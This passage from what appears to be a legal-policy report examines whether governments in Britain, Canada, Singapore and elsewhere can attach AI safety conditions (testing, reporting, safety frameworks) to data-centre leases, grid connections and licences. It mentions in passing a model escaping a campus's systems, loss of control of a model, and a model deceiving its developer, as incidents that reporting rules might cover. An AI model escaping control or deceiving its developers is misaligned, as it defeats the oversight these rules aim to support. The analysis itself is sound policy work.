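The reporting condition is the strongest of the three. A British order could require the tenant to tell the government within 72 hours if someone steals a model from the campus, breaks into its systems or loses control of a model running there. These incidents are all connected to the lease. The duty imposes little burden, so it should be proportionate, and the Vodafone and Three order already requires regular security updates. The full reporting condition is harder to defend because it would also cover incidents elsewhere whose only link to England is that the model involved also runs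 there.

The testing condition is less certain. Ministers would have a reasonable case for testing how well a model resists theft, or whether it can escape from the campus's systems. They would have a weaker case for testing whether the model helps users make weapons, unless they could show that the campus made the model possible or brought its release forward. The IonQ order is some evidence that independent assessment is an acceptable kind of condition, but IonQ accepted the order, so no court has examined it.

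A condition requiring the developer to meet a safety standard would be lawful in part. Ministers could probably require access controls, staff vetting and protection against model theft at the campus, much as they did with EDF. They would have trouble making the developer follow a framework that governs its work in every country. In Canada, the developer might agree to that in an undertaking, particularly if it already publishes such a framework under Californian law.

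If British ministers clear the lease without conditions, they must normally wait for another trigger event, such as an extension of the lease, before they can impose any. If they impose even a modest reporting duty, they keep an order in place that they can later vary without waiting for the tenant to sign another lease. A court would probably expect any new terms to meet the same tests as the original ones.

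## Can a government attach conditions to a grid connection?

A cloud company that builds in Germany may never face investment screening, and one that expands an existing Canadian business may avoid it too. But a 500 MW campus needs a grid connection unless it generates all its own electricity, and usually only one network company can provide that connection. A government may therefore want to attach an AI safety condition to it. However, the law has long stopped electricity companies from choosing among their customers. Electricity is now so scarce in some places that governments have begun to choose for them, and the legal position of a safety condition depends on how each government gave itself the authority to do so.

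### The duty to serve

Electricity networks are normally monopolies, since it rarely makes sense to build a second set of wires down the same street. In *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)*, a British Columbia Court of Appeal decision, Justice Riley (2025) describes the resulting bargain, which Canadian lawyers call the regulatory compact. The utility gets the exclusive right to sell in its area, at rates that give its investors a fair return. In exchange, it must serve every customer there and accept price regulation.

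British Columbia's Utilities Commission Act normally requires a utility to connect a property on request if it lies within 200 metres of a supply line. The utility must also provide service "without undue discrimination" to everyone who is reasonably entitled to it and agrees to pay the established rates.

Utilities may treat different kinds of customer differently, so most disputes are about whether a difference in treatment is "undue". Courts have objected when the difference depended on who the customer was or what it did with the supply. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against Toronto in 1893 for denying federal buildings a discount on water, and against Hamilton in 1907 for charging distilleries more than other businesses.

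One of the older cases, decided in Ontario in 1951, is close to the AI problem. St. Lawrence Rendering ran a plant in Cornwall that processed animal waste. The public disapproved of its noxious emissions, so the city passed by-laws to cut off its water. The court struck down the by-laws because the statute let the city cut off a customer only for not paying the water bill. Cornwall may have had good reason to act against the emissions, but it could not use the water supply to do it. A utility that disconnected a data centre because its tenant refused AI testing would be doing much the same thing.

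A condition imposed for a financial reason can still be unlawful if it is based on the customer rather than the customer's consumption. In *Chastain v. British Columbia Hydro and Power Authority* (1972), the utility demanded security deposits from customers who seemed likely to default because of their finances. The court held that the utility had no authority to demand them, because a utility must not discriminate unreasonably between customers who are "similarly situated".

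The British Columbia Utilities Commission has made the same distinction. In 2015 it approved a separate rate for shore power, the electricity that ships draw while docked, because those customers had distinctive features that justified one. In 2017 it rejected the idea of a cheaper rate for low-income households, which would have depended on personal characteristics.

On these principles, a utility acting alone could charge the campus a special rate for its very large and nearly constant demand. It could not refuse to serve the campus over how the tenant tests its models, because whether a model has been tested does not affect its electricity use.

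### The cryptocurrency pause in British Columbia

Conifex, a forestry and power company, wanted to expand into high-performance computing. In April 2022 it asked BC Hydro, the publicly owned utility that supplies about 95% of British Columbia's electricity, to connect two sites of 150 MW each, at Salmon Valley and Ashton Creek. Conifex planned to mine cryptocurrency there first and take on AI customers later.

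Many other miners had applied. According to evidence before the court, serving all of them would have taken about 16 million megawatt-hours a year, enough for 1.5 million homes in a province where BC Hydro had 2 million residential customers. BC Hydro had not planned for any of this demand.

In December 2022 British Columbia's cabinet ordered the Utilities Commission to release BC Hydro from its duty to serve new cryptocurrency mines for 18 months. The order named four projects, including both of Conifex's, and BC Hydro removed the two Conifex sites from its connection queue. Conifex sought judicial review and lost in February 2024, then lost again on appeal in March 2025.

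Conifex mainly argued that the order discriminated by end use. Section 3 of the Act lets cabinet direct the commission to use its own powers, which do not include authorising undue discrimination. Conifex said it differed from other industrial customers only in what it meant to do with the electricity. Cost did not set it apart, because it would pay for its own connection and the existing tariffs required BC Hydro to supply a new site only when the utility was able to.

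The Court of Appeal rejected this on two grounds. The first was that cryptocurrency mines use electricity differently. They run almost continuously, and Conifex's two sites would have used about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year. That is more than twice as much as BC Hydro's largest existing customer site uses, and almost half the expected output of Site C, a $16 billion dam then under construction. Even if Conifex paid for its own connection, the extra demand could force BC Hydro into unplanned spending and raise everyone's rates. Cabinet could therefore reasonably conclude that the discrimination was not undue.

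On the second ground, the order would have been valid even if it had been discriminatory. Under section 3, the commission must obey a cabinet direction despite almost any other provision of the Act. Riley reasoned that the commission is an expert regulator while cabinet sets energy policy, so cabinet is not limited to the considerations that bind the commission. Cabinet could act for "any number of policy reasons", provided the order was not contrary to the Act's broader objectives. The court thought those objectives could reasonably include meeting the public's present and future energy needs in line with the government's energy policy.

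Conifex also complained that the commission could normally release a utility from its duty only after a hearing. The court held that cabinet could dispense with the hearing, which would have been pointless because the commission had to obey the order regardless.

### How far the ruling would stretch

The first ground does little for AI safety. In May 2024 Conifex told BC Hydro that it would use the sites for AI and machine learning instead of cryptocurrency. It argued that its applications could go ahead unaltered because the change did not affect what it was asking for. The court left that dispute to the commission. But if the demand is the same, concern about electricity consumption justifies restricting both uses or neither, and it gives no basis for treating a careful AI developer differently from a careless one.

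The second ground would help a government more. Its lawyers would quote the remark about policy reasons and point out that a testing condition is not *contrary* to anyone's energy needs. The developer would reply that the court was describing energy policy throughout, and that the pause gave ministers time to study how a new industry would affect the power supply. The developer probably has the stronger argument. If a direction only had to avoid conflict with the Act's objectives, cabinet could use an electricity statute to regulate almost anything that runs on electricity, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against improper purpose.

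The judge who first heard the case thought that a complete moratorium, as opposed to a pause, would need new legislation. In May 2024 the legislature added section 21.1 to the Act, expressly allowing cabinet to make regulations about electricity for cryptocurrency mining. Cabinet used this power on the day the first pause expired to keep Conifex's two sites off the grid for another 18 months.

A later case from Newfoundland and Labrador also depended on express words in a statute. Blake (2025) reports in *Electricity supply for cryptocurrency mining* that Blockchain Labrador had already built a cryptocurrency data centre in Wabush and begun running it. The company asked for 20 MW of guaranteed supply and got a temporary 7.75 MW, which the utility had promised to a mine that did not need it yet. The province's statute gives customers a right to non-discriminatory access but lets cabinet exempt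 the utility from providing it. Cabinet granted an exemption for cryptocurrency customers, which did not cover surplus power or existing customers. The company's temporary agreement did not make it an existing customer.

The Court of Appeal ruled against Blockchain Labrador in 2025. The company had challenged the regulator's decision to apply the exemption, not the exemption itself, so the ruling adds little on how far cabinet can discriminate. But as Blake points out, this data centre was already operating, while Conifex's were only proposals, and the result was the same. Starting up on temporary power therefore does not give a company a permanent right to it.

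These cases suggest a fairly clear rule for Canada. A utility or regulator can safely distinguish between customers by how much electricity they use, when and where they use it, and what their use costs others. If a government wants to distinguish between them by what their computing is for, it should get the legislature to authorise that expressly.

### Ontario's power to choose

Ontario has obtained such wording for data centres in general. The government complained that utilities had to connect every data centre "indiscriminately", in the words of Michael Parsa MPP's *Ontario's Energy Plan Unlocking Opportunities in the Digital Economy*. According to Harricks and Shyaka of the law firm Gowling WLG, the queue of applicants may have reached 10,000 MW. That would equal twenty campuses the size of the English one.

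Ontario's Bill 40, which became law in December 2025, creates an exception to the principle of non-discrimination and lets the government set requirements that a data centre must meet before it connects (Torys' *Key takeaways and next steps on new energy law* (2025)). The new rule is section 28.1 of the Electricity Act, 1998. Under the original bill, a network company may not connect or reconnect a "specified load facility" until the facility meets requirements set by regulation (Mondaq's *An addendum to connecting data centres in Ontario*). The term covers data centres that fit criteria also set by regulation. The requirements may include criteria on economic development and job creation (Blakes' *Ontario proposes expediting regulatory approvals for energy infrastructure projects with Bill 40*).

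Almost everything therefore depends on the regulation, which the province has been slow to write. The Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines' *New Requirements for Data Centres Seeking to Connect to the Electricity Grid* (2025) proposed that covered projects would need the energy minister's approval, and suggested a threshold of 50 MW. Almost a year later, the ministry's *Economic and Strategic Assessment Framework for New Data Centres* (2026) described the government as still only "considering drafting" such a regulation.

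What it had produced by then was a draft of its criteria. The Government of Ontario's *Data Centre Playbook* (2026), dated 13 August, divides the assessment of a project in two. A system impact assessment covers whether the grid can take the project, what reinforcement it needs, and whether the company will pay the full cost or bring its own generation. A strategic priority assessment then compares the project with three "pillars":

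- economic development, including jobs, investment, local suppliers and access to computing power for Ontario's smaller businesses;
- data security and digital sovereignty, including cybersecurity and a preference for Canadian owners and operators;
- community investment and public confidence, including training, local support and environmental impact.

McCarthy Tétrault's *Ontario launches Data Centre Playbook* treats the pillars as requirements that every large project must meet. The government, however, calls the Playbook a way to "provide input into" its decision and gives the pillars most importance where projects compete for scarce capacity. Under that wording, a project could do badly on one pillar and still get its connection.

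The final Playbook followed on 30 November 2026. It applies to projects over 50 MW whose applications began on or after 3 June 2025, according to Freeman (2026), in *Ontario proposes higher electricity rates for AI data centres*. The province also announced legislation that is expected to let the energy minister, Stephen Lecce, approve connections conditionally. Section 28.1 sets requirements that a company must meet before it connects, but a power to approve conditionally might let the minister set terms that still apply after connection, depending on how the legislature words it.

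### Does the Playbook touch on AI safety?

The draft criteria do not mention model testing, AI incidents, safety frameworks or the kind of AI work a site will do. The closest criterion is advancing Ontario's cybersecurity objectives, which could plausibly include protecting models from theft. The AI industrial strategy that the province published alongside the final Playbook has a pillar on AI governance and safety, but Freeman reports that the pillar concerns the public sector.

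In a different part of electricity law, Ontario proposed making a financial benefit depend on a company's statement about its computing. The benefit came from a scheme that rewards large customers for cutting their electricity use at peak times. To keep access to it under the August proposal for a separate data-centre electricity rate, existing data centres would have had to attest that they were not mining cryptocurrency. An attestation that every frontier model on site has been through government testing would take the same form, though it would have much less to do with electricity.

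The criteria can also change. The August draft listed environmental impact as one item under the community pillar. By November, environmental performance had become a separate key factor for approval, according to the Pembina Institute's *Ontario data centre framework points Canadian policy in a constructive direction*. Ministers could probably add an AI safety criterion to the Playbook within months.

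A common complaint about the draft was that it did too little to enforce the promises companies make to meet its criteria. In The Pointer's *‘Huge gaps’ in Doug Ford’s data centre plan, advocates say* (2026), one critic found no enforcement action in the draft for a company that wins approval partly by promising closed-loop cooling and then fails to install it. Katie Steinfeld, who created the Ontario Data Centres Tracker, added that the province had given no details of reporting requirements. The policy newsletter orbitpolicy, in *A Quick Look at Ontario's Data Centre Playbook*, welcomed parts of the draft but found that it included little on enforcement.

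This would be a bigger problem for safety promises than for cooling promises. A company installs a cooling system once, and an inspector can see whether it is there. A developer's compliance with its safety framework has to be checked again for every model, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The government may not even know that a frontier developer is on the site. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, argues that the public should be able to find out before approval who owns a data centre and what it will be used for. A minister would need to know at least that much to decide whether an AI condition was relevant.

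### Could Ontario add a testing requirement?

If cabinet made a regulation under section 28.1 requiring frontier developers on large sites to submit their models for testing, the express exception to non-discrimination would defeat Conifex's main argument, because Ontario no longer has to show that one data centre uses electricity differently from another. A challenger could still argue that the regulation had an improper purpose.

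The developer would say that cabinet was still acting under an electricity statute. It would accept that a government short of power can sensibly give it to whoever creates the most jobs, but would argue that model testing has no bearing on how much power there is or who makes the best economic use of it. The government would answer that a legislature that let ministers consider jobs clearly did not confine them to electrical questions, and that security is already one of the criteria.

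A court would ask only whether cabinet's reading of the Act was reasonable, so the government has a real chance of winning, and a better one than under the general power in the Conifex case. Much of that chance depends on the government using the regulation. If the minister instead applied an unpublished AI criterion to one company's application, the decision would look much more like the cancellation of Frank Roncarelli's liquor licence.

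### British Columbia since Conifex

British Columbia now rations power to data centres through a competitive call, which offers 300 MW for AI projects and 100 MW for other data centres over two years. The split distinguishes projects by end use, which is what Conifex complained about. The province has legislated to control how electricity goes to such new industries.

The 500 MW campus would exceed the whole call, and Conifex's two sites would have used up the entire AI share. This scarcity of power gives the province a strong bargaining position. Bidders compete on what they offer, so a developer that already publishes a safety framework under Californian law might commit to it in a bid with little extra effort. If the supply agreement repeated that commitment, BC Hydro could enforce it as a contract term without having to show that it had the power to impose it on an unwilling customer.

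Turning down a bidder because it offered no safety commitment is riskier. The rejected bidder could argue, as Shell did against Vancouver, that a public body needs a proper purpose even when choosing whom to do business with. The province would be safer if cabinet first named AI safety as a criterion under a statute that allowed it to.

### Great Britain

British law also starts from a duty to connect. Under the Electricity Act 1989, companies that run local networks must generally connect premises when the owner or occupier asks. A 500 MW campus would probably connect to the high-voltage transmission network instead, where the companies' licences require them to offer terms and not to discriminate between applicants.

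For years applicants were served in the order they applied, and speculative projects clogged the queue. Reforms approved in 2025 moved projects ready to build ahead of those that were not. Electricity generators also had to fit the government's plan for clean power. Large users such as data centres faced no equivalent test, so the reforms sorted them only by readiness.

The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 lets ministers or Ofgem, the energy regulator, change licences, industry codes and connection agreements to improve how network companies manage connections, including the order in which they make them. In March 2026 the government set out a plan to name certain projects as "strategic demand", and Ofgem followed with its own proposals on the demand queue in July.

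If ministers can name strategic projects, they could in theory decline to name a campus whose tenant refuses to work with the AI Security Institute. But Parliament gave them that power so that they could manage connections. Moving a hospital or a steelworks up the queue because it most needs a scarce connection fits that purpose, but moving a data centre down because of its tenant's testing record looks more like Leicester City Council taking the recreation ground away from the rugby club. Ofgem would be in an even weaker position, because its principal objective is to protect energy consumers' interests.

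Ministers could more easily use the voluntary Data Centre Covenant, under which companies that make certain commitments get help connecting to the grid earlier. They could add cooperation with the institute to those commitments. This carries less legal risk because a company could refuse, but whoever provides the help must still use their powers lawfully. If the covenant became the only realistic way to get electricity this decade, a court might not regard it as voluntary.

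### Quebec, Ireland and New South Wales

Quebec moved to selection by ministers before Ontario did. It started with cryptocurrency miners. Its energy regulator suspended their connection requests in 2019, and Hydro-Québec, the public utility, later charged them more and capped the power available to them, as Riley notes. Since 2023, new industrial demand of 5 MW or more has needed authorisation from a minister, who weighs its effects on the grid and the economy and its social and environmental consequences. The word "social" is about the most promising basis in electricity law for considering AI safety, although a court might take it to cover only the project's effects on Quebecers, not a model's effects on its users worldwide.

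Ireland has relied on the older principle. Data centres use so much of the country's electricity that its regulator has imposed special connection rules on them. Under the policy it adopted in December 2025, large new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand and support new renewable supply. These obligations are heavy, but they all concern electricity, so they give Irish officials no obvious basis for asking what the computers are doing.

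In New South Wales, a bill introduced in August 2026 would let a minister authorise or prohibit grid access for facilities that can draw 5 MW or more (PV Tech's *Australia’s data centre energy rules take shape as AEMC publishes framework*). The government says it aims to manage data centres and spare other large users such as hospitals, and regulations would distinguish between the two. Distinguishing facilities by type falls short of distinguishing data centres by how safely their tenants build AI.

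### The three conditions at the point of connection

A reporting condition limited to incidents that threaten the electricity supply would be lawful almost anywhere. A sudden loss of 500 MW is a serious problem for the grid operator, and the rule treats customers differently based on their effect on the electricity system, which even the oldest cases allow.

| Host state | Safety-standard condition | Testing condition | Reporting condition |
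|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Arguable for cybersecurity, doubtful for a whole framework | Arguable if a regulation requires it | Strong for grid incidents, arguable for other security incidents |
| British Columbia | Possible as a term that a bidder offers | Possible as a term that a bidder offers | Strong for grid incidents, otherwise as an offered term |
| Great Britain | Weak, except as a voluntary commitment | Weak, except as a voluntary commitment | Strong for grid incidents only |
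| Quebec | Arguable as a social consequence | Arguable as a social consequence | Strong for grid incidents, arguable beyond them |
| Ireland | Weak | Weak | Strong for grid incidents only |

All of these powers bind the grid customer, which is the cloud subsidiary. Unlike a planning condition, a connection condition therefore applies to the tenant only through the lease. A minister who can attach conditions to an approval could ask to see the relevant lease clause before granting it.

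Conditions are awkward to enforce after connection, because the obvious sanction, switching off the power, would affect every customer on the site, possibly including hospitals and banks, when only one tenant had failed to file an incident report. Without express statutory authority, it would also repeat Cornwall's mistake with the rendering plant. Governments have a more usable sanction while a campus is still growing. Conifex planned to take the power for each of its sites in three phases of 50 MW. If a 500 MW campus connected in stages and each stage needed its own approval, the minister could withhold the next 100 MW until the tenant complied, but would lose that leverage once the last stage was running.

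## Can a state license data centres or ration their capacity?

British Columbia and Ontario can choose between data centres because they control the electricity, whereas Singapore chooses directly. Its government decides how much new capacity the country can support, invites companies to bid for it and rejects most of them. It could easily give extra marks to a bidder that promised to have AI models tested, but holding the winner to that promise for the life of the building would be harder.

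### Permits by right and competitions

Some permits are a matter of right. Under Germany's state building codes, the authority must grant a building permit if the project breaks none of the rules it has to check. Officials therefore cannot lawfully withhold the permit until the developer makes a promise about AI safety. If they refuse, the developer can ask a court to order them to issue it.

Other licences leave officials some discretion, such as a power to refuse in the public interest. A company that is refused despite meeting every published requirement has a decent argument in court. It doesn't have that argument when the state is rationing a fixed amount of capacity. If twenty companies compete for 200 MW in 50 MW lots, sixteen will lose however good their proposals are, and they can complain only that the comparison was unfair or unlawful.

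### Singapore's pause and its two calls

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the strain on its energy and land (Koh, 2026, *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*). It did not need a special Act because the state owns most of the country's land. It paused the release of land for data centres and the building of new ones on state land.

Since 2022 the main way to get new capacity has been a competition called the Data Centre – Call for Application. The Economic Development Board (EDB), a public body that works to attract investment, runs it with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the telecoms and media regulator.

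| | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Awarded | 80 MW, in 2023 | 200 MW, provisionally, in August 2026 |
| Winners | Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and AirTrunk with ByteDance | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |
| Required power usage effectiveness | 1.3 | 1.25 or better |

Power usage effectiveness is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a perfect score is 1.

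EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) sets out the criteria for the second call. Bidders had to show how they would strengthen Singapore as a "trusted hub" for technologies such as AI, state their planned spending, and propose research, training or partnerships. They also had to power at least half of the new capacity from approved green sources. The criteria did not include model testing, incident reporting or safety frameworks.

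More than 20 companies applied, according to Xinhua's *Singapore allocates 200MW data center capacity to 4 operators* (2026). Koh reports that the agencies said they chose the winners partly because the companies would bring advanced AI computing to Singapore and do research with local partners. All four are established operators that mainly rent space to other companies, whereas the winners of the first call included Microsoft and ByteDance, which develop AI models.

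The 500 MW English campus would need two and a half times the capacity of the whole second call. A company planning a campus that large in Singapore would probably use a separate route, the Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme, which EDB reserves for proposals with "transformative and outsized" benefits. Officials could more easily ask for AI safety terms there, because they would be discussing one project with one company.

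EDB's fact sheet names no statute as the basis for the second call. Until now the system has rested on administrative policy, backed by the state's control of land. That control still matters because two of the four winners plan to build on Jurong Island, where JTC, the state's industrial landlord, is developing a data-centre park. JTC could in principle write commitments into its leases.

### The Digital Infrastructure Bill

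Singapore's Parliament passed a dedicated data-centre law on 7 October 2026 with support from every MP (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The law takes effect on a date the minister chooses, and officials were still working out the detailed rules in October.

The law creates two licences. One covers the security and resilience of large cloud services and of data centres of 10 MW or more that serve outside customers. The other, the DC licence, applies to anyone who operates a data centre of 3 MW or more, with exceptions for some public and university sites. The DC licence mainly concerns energy efficiency, but also gives the competitions a statutory basis.

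The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), as introduced in September, lets the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) allocate limited capacity through a competition or, without one, to applicants whose business is likely to be of significant economic or strategic importance. IMDA must consider an applicant's experience, its energy and water efficiency, and the public interest. It may also consider "any other matters and evidence that may be relevant" and economic and strategic importance, on which it must take the Economic Development Board's opinion. It can refuse a licence on public-interest or national security grounds.

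IMDA may attach "any conditions" it decides on, including conditions for a single company. One condition mentioned in the bill requires a licensee to keep the promises in its licence application that concern business activities of economic or strategic importance. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) says in *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) that the purpose is to hold companies that win scarce capacity accountable for the commitments they made to get it.

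The winners of the second call bid before this law existed. The bill refers to promises made in a licence application, so officials will presumably want the winners to repeat the commitments in their bids when they apply. MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) says that these conditions generally will not apply to existing data centres, so they probably will not cover most of Singapore's current capacity of more than 1.6 GW.

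### Registration in Norway

Norway requires much less. Data-centre operators must register with the communications regulator, Nkom, under an electronic communications Act in force since January 2025. When ministers proposed the duty in 2024, they said operators would have to disclose who owned and managed the site and what kinds of digital service it provided. Operators must also keep their services adequately secure, and Nkom can order them to fix shortcomings.

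Ministers said openly that they wanted to know which data centres were in the country so that they could keep out the kinds they did not want, such as those mining cryptocurrency. Registration does not itself let Nkom turn away a lawful business. In June 2025 the government announced separate plans for a temporary ban on new sites that mine cryptocurrency with the methods that use the most electricity.

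A register could help with AI safety in the same way. If operators had to disclose that a tenant trains frontier models, the government would at least know which sites a later law should cover.

### Limits by use and location

Malaysia vets projects through both national and state bodies. Johor, the state next to Singapore, set up a committee in 2024 to examine applications, with particular attention to water and power. The committee rejected almost a third of them in its first few months. In 2026 the national government began restricting new non-AI data centres, according to Tech Stories' *S'pore, M'sia just changed the data centre game* (2026). To apply that rule, officials must ask what the computers are for, but a company can change what it runs after approval. The rule also favours AI sites as a class, whether or not their tenants are careful.

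The Netherlands restricts data centres by size and location. After a dispute over a campus that Meta planned at Zeewolde, the government in 2022 blocked new hyperscale data centres in most of the country, and it later made the restriction permanent. The rule covers sites larger than 10 hectares with a connection of 70 MW or more, and makes exceptions for two areas in the north, at Eemshaven and Middenmeer. The English campus would almost certainly be too big to build anywhere else in the Netherlands. The rule applies regardless of who the tenant is or how it behaves, so it gives a minister no occasion to discuss AI safety with the company.

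Other countries are moving towards dedicated laws. Lee reports that Thailand froze approvals in 2026 while it developed national standards, and that Spain and Australia are working on legislation. Bills in South Korea's National Assembly aim mainly to speed up permits for AI data centres and ease the power rules they face, which would give officials fewer chances to ask for something in return.

None of these governments is known to have scored applicants on AI safety, although several distinguish between uses of computing, as British Columbia does in its power call. A government that already asks what the computing is for could also ask how the developer tests its models, but it would need a legal basis for scoring the answer.

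### Is a scoring criterion safer than a condition?

A government might hope to avoid the rule against improper purpose by awarding bidders points for AI safety instead of requiring it, because no bidder would have to earn the points.

In Britain and Canada, at least, a public body that scores bids may give marks only for things relevant to the power it is using. This applies even when the bidder offers them voluntarily, as in the Gloucestershire wind turbine case, or when the body is only choosing its suppliers, as Vancouver was when it boycotted Shell.

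Singapore's courts also enforce the limits of broadly worded powers. In *Tan Seet Eng v Attorney-General* (2015), the Court of Appeal ordered the release of an alleged football match-fixer whom a minister had detained without trial under a public safety law. The minister's stated grounds mostly concerned matches abroad and did not show a threat to public safety in Singapore. An AI criterion aimed at harm to people in other countries could face a similar objection. However, the minister soon issued a new detention order with fuller grounds, and a government that lost a case over its criteria could also rerun the competition with better reasons.

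The Digital Infrastructure Bill gives a Singaporean official more legal grounds to rely on than planning law gives an English council. It expressly lets IMDA consider strategic importance and Singapore's international standing, and the second call was for a "trusted" AI hub. IMDA could reasonably argue that testing the models a hub hosts is part of making it trusted. The company would reply that the DC licence exists to save energy and get economic value from scarce capacity. IMDA probably has the stronger argument, provided it publishes the testing criterion before bids close.

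The main advantage of a scoring criterion is that it is hard for losing bidders to challenge in practice. They have to show both that the criterion was unlawful and that it affected the outcome. Singapore's agencies assess bids "holistically", so a losing company may never learn whether AI safety affected its result. English courts must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. Even a successful challenger usually wins only a fresh comparison of the bids, and the original winners may have started building by then. Bidders who hope to enter the next call also have reason not to challenge the result.

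Under the Singapore bill, a company that fails to get a licence can ask IMDA to reconsider and then appeal to the minister, whose decision is final. A court could probably review whether the minister acted lawfully, but no independent body would reassess the bids.

Losing bidders sometimes win court challenges on procedural grounds. In 2000 Britain's National Lottery Commission rejected both bids for the lottery licence and then gave only one bidder, the People's Lottery, extra time to improve its offer. The High Court held that this was unfair to the other bidder, Camelot, which eventually won the licence. A government that asked only its favoured bidder to add a safety promise after the deadline would risk losing in court for the same reason.

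EU law is more explicit for member states. Under Article 12 of the Services Directive, a state that limits permits because a natural resource or technical capacity is scarce must use an impartial, transparent and publicised selection procedure. It may consider public health, environmental protection and other overriding public interests, including public security. The Directive would probably apply to a call for data-centre projects, in which case a selection criterion on model theft or severe misuse would have a reasonable legal basis.

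### The three conditions in a Singapore-style call

A *safety-standard condition* is easy to score. Bidders could earn points if every frontier developer on the site publishes and follows a safety framework. Large developers already publish frameworks under Californian law, so most serious bidders would score the same and the criterion would rarely decide who wins. It would still be useful, because IMDA could turn each winner's promise into a licence condition.

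A *testing condition* would affect the bidders more unequally. Singapore has an AI safety institute, and a company that develops models, such as Microsoft, could promise to give the institute access to each model before release. An operator such as Equinix could make that promise only if its tenants agreed. It may not know who its tenants will be when it bids, and some potential tenants would rent elsewhere to avoid the obligation.

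IMDA may not need the competition to impose a *reporting condition*. Holders of the security licence must report whatever cybersecurity incidents and disruptions IMDA prescribes. The bill treats a loss of confidentiality of data stored through a service as an impairment of that service, so IMDA could plausibly require a cloud company to report the theft of a model from its machines. Requiring a report when a model deceives its developer while the service runs normally would be harder.

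All three conditions face the same difficulty. The law licenses whoever controls the building's operating, maintenance and environmental policies, which is normally the operator rather than its tenants. Under the bill, an operator can be responsible for the energy efficiency of equipment that a customer installed, which is a useful precedent for making it responsible for what a tenant does. But the ministry has said it will not impose such requirements at first, because operators may not own or manage their customers' servers. It also intends to exclude customer-owned equipment beyond the operator's control from the security rules for shared sites, according to MDDI. Given this reluctance, officials are unlikely to hold operators responsible for the models their tenants run.

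### After the award

The government has more bargaining power before the award, when twenty companies want something only it can give, than afterwards, when the winners already have the capacity and the government wants the buildings finished.

On paper, Singapore can severely punish a licensee that breaks its commitments. If a licensee breaches a condition and keeps operating, IMDA can fine it S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. IMDA can also shorten the licence, suspend it for up to a year, revoke it or reduce the amount of computing power the site may run. Licensees must report on their compliance, normally every year, and IMDA can require an audit.

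Shutting a data centre could harm the public more than the broken commitment did. MDDI notes that when a cooling system failed at one in October 2023, 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions failed at major Singapore banks. IMDA is therefore unlikely to shut a data centre over one tenant's skipped model evaluation. Reducing the centre's permitted computing power is more proportionate, particularly if the lease lets the operator pass the cut on to the tenant at fault.

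IMDA must also consider EDB's opinion before using its licensing sanctions over a broken economic or strategic commitment. EDB knows what the company promised, but its job is to attract investment, so it may prefer to renegotiate, which is easier when the promises are vague. An auditor can measure power usage effectiveness, but not whether a company has strengthened a trusted hub. A safety commitment would need to be as precise as an efficiency target, naming the models it covers, the institute that tests them and the deadline.

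The government keeps some influence because companies apply again for more capacity. EDB and IMDA will review the need for a third call in 18 to 24 months, and Equinix won capacity in both earlier calls. IMDA can also add or change licence conditions at any time, normally after giving the company at least 28 days to comment. It could therefore impose a reporting duty years after the award, when the tenant and its models are known, although the new condition would have to serve the purposes of the Act.

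## What do critical-infrastructure and cyber-resilience laws require of data centres?

Singapore's new licences impose security and reporting duties for as long as the data centre runs. Other countries impose similar duties without a licence, through laws that cover any data centre above a certain size or with certain customers. Governments can use these laws without waiting for a company to ask for land or electricity. The laws are meant to provide security, which is much closer to AI safety than traffic or drainage is. But legislatures wrote them to protect computers from attack and failure, and much of the danger from frontier AI comes from what the computers are running.

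### From designation to binding duties

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. It promised them a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and help coordinating the emergency services. The designation is a policy with no statutory basis, so it did not oblige any operator to secure its site or report an incident.

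The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 impose binding duties on providers of essential services such as electricity, water and hospitals, and on online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. The American cloud company may already owe duties for the cloud services it sells in Britain, but the regulations do not cover data centres as such.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change that. It was introduced in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to DSIT's *Explanatory Notes* (2025), but is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Gowling WLG notes that, even after the Bill passes, the data-centre duties will start only when ministers make secondary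 legislation, and that the government must also write codes of practice.

### What the British Bill would require

The Bill as introduced covers data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if a company runs the centre only for its own purposes. The English campus would exceed either threshold many times over. The thresholds are based only on size, so a centre above them has the same duties whether it runs frontier models or stores payroll records. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed an amendment to let Ofcom, the communications regulator, add smaller centres whose failure would seriously affect the economy or daily life (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

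The cloud subsidiary would answer to Ofcom for the data centre. The Information Commission, the data protection regulator, would supervise cloud services, so the subsidiary's group might also answer to it for computing the group rents out over the internet.

The central duty is to take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to the systems the service depends on. At the campus, these would include access controls, backup power and protection of the network that runs the cooling. A code of practice could plausibly add safeguards against the theft of AI models, which would achieve part of what the safety-standard condition requires even if that condition were never attached.

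An operator would have to notify the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of becoming aware of a reportable incident and send it a fuller report within 72 hours. The operator would then have to identify customers likely to have been harmed and tell them what happened, Business Quarter reports. This gives the tenant information from the cloud subsidiary. A government worried about frontier models needs the cloud subsidiary to get information from the tenant, but the Bill as introduced does not require a tenant to tell its landlord anything.

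Under the Bill as introduced, the maximum fine for serious breaches, including failure to report, is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement will also depend on regulators' staffing. In November 2026 a House of Lords committee urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation and ensure regulators had enough resources (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

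### Australia, the EU, Singapore and Canada

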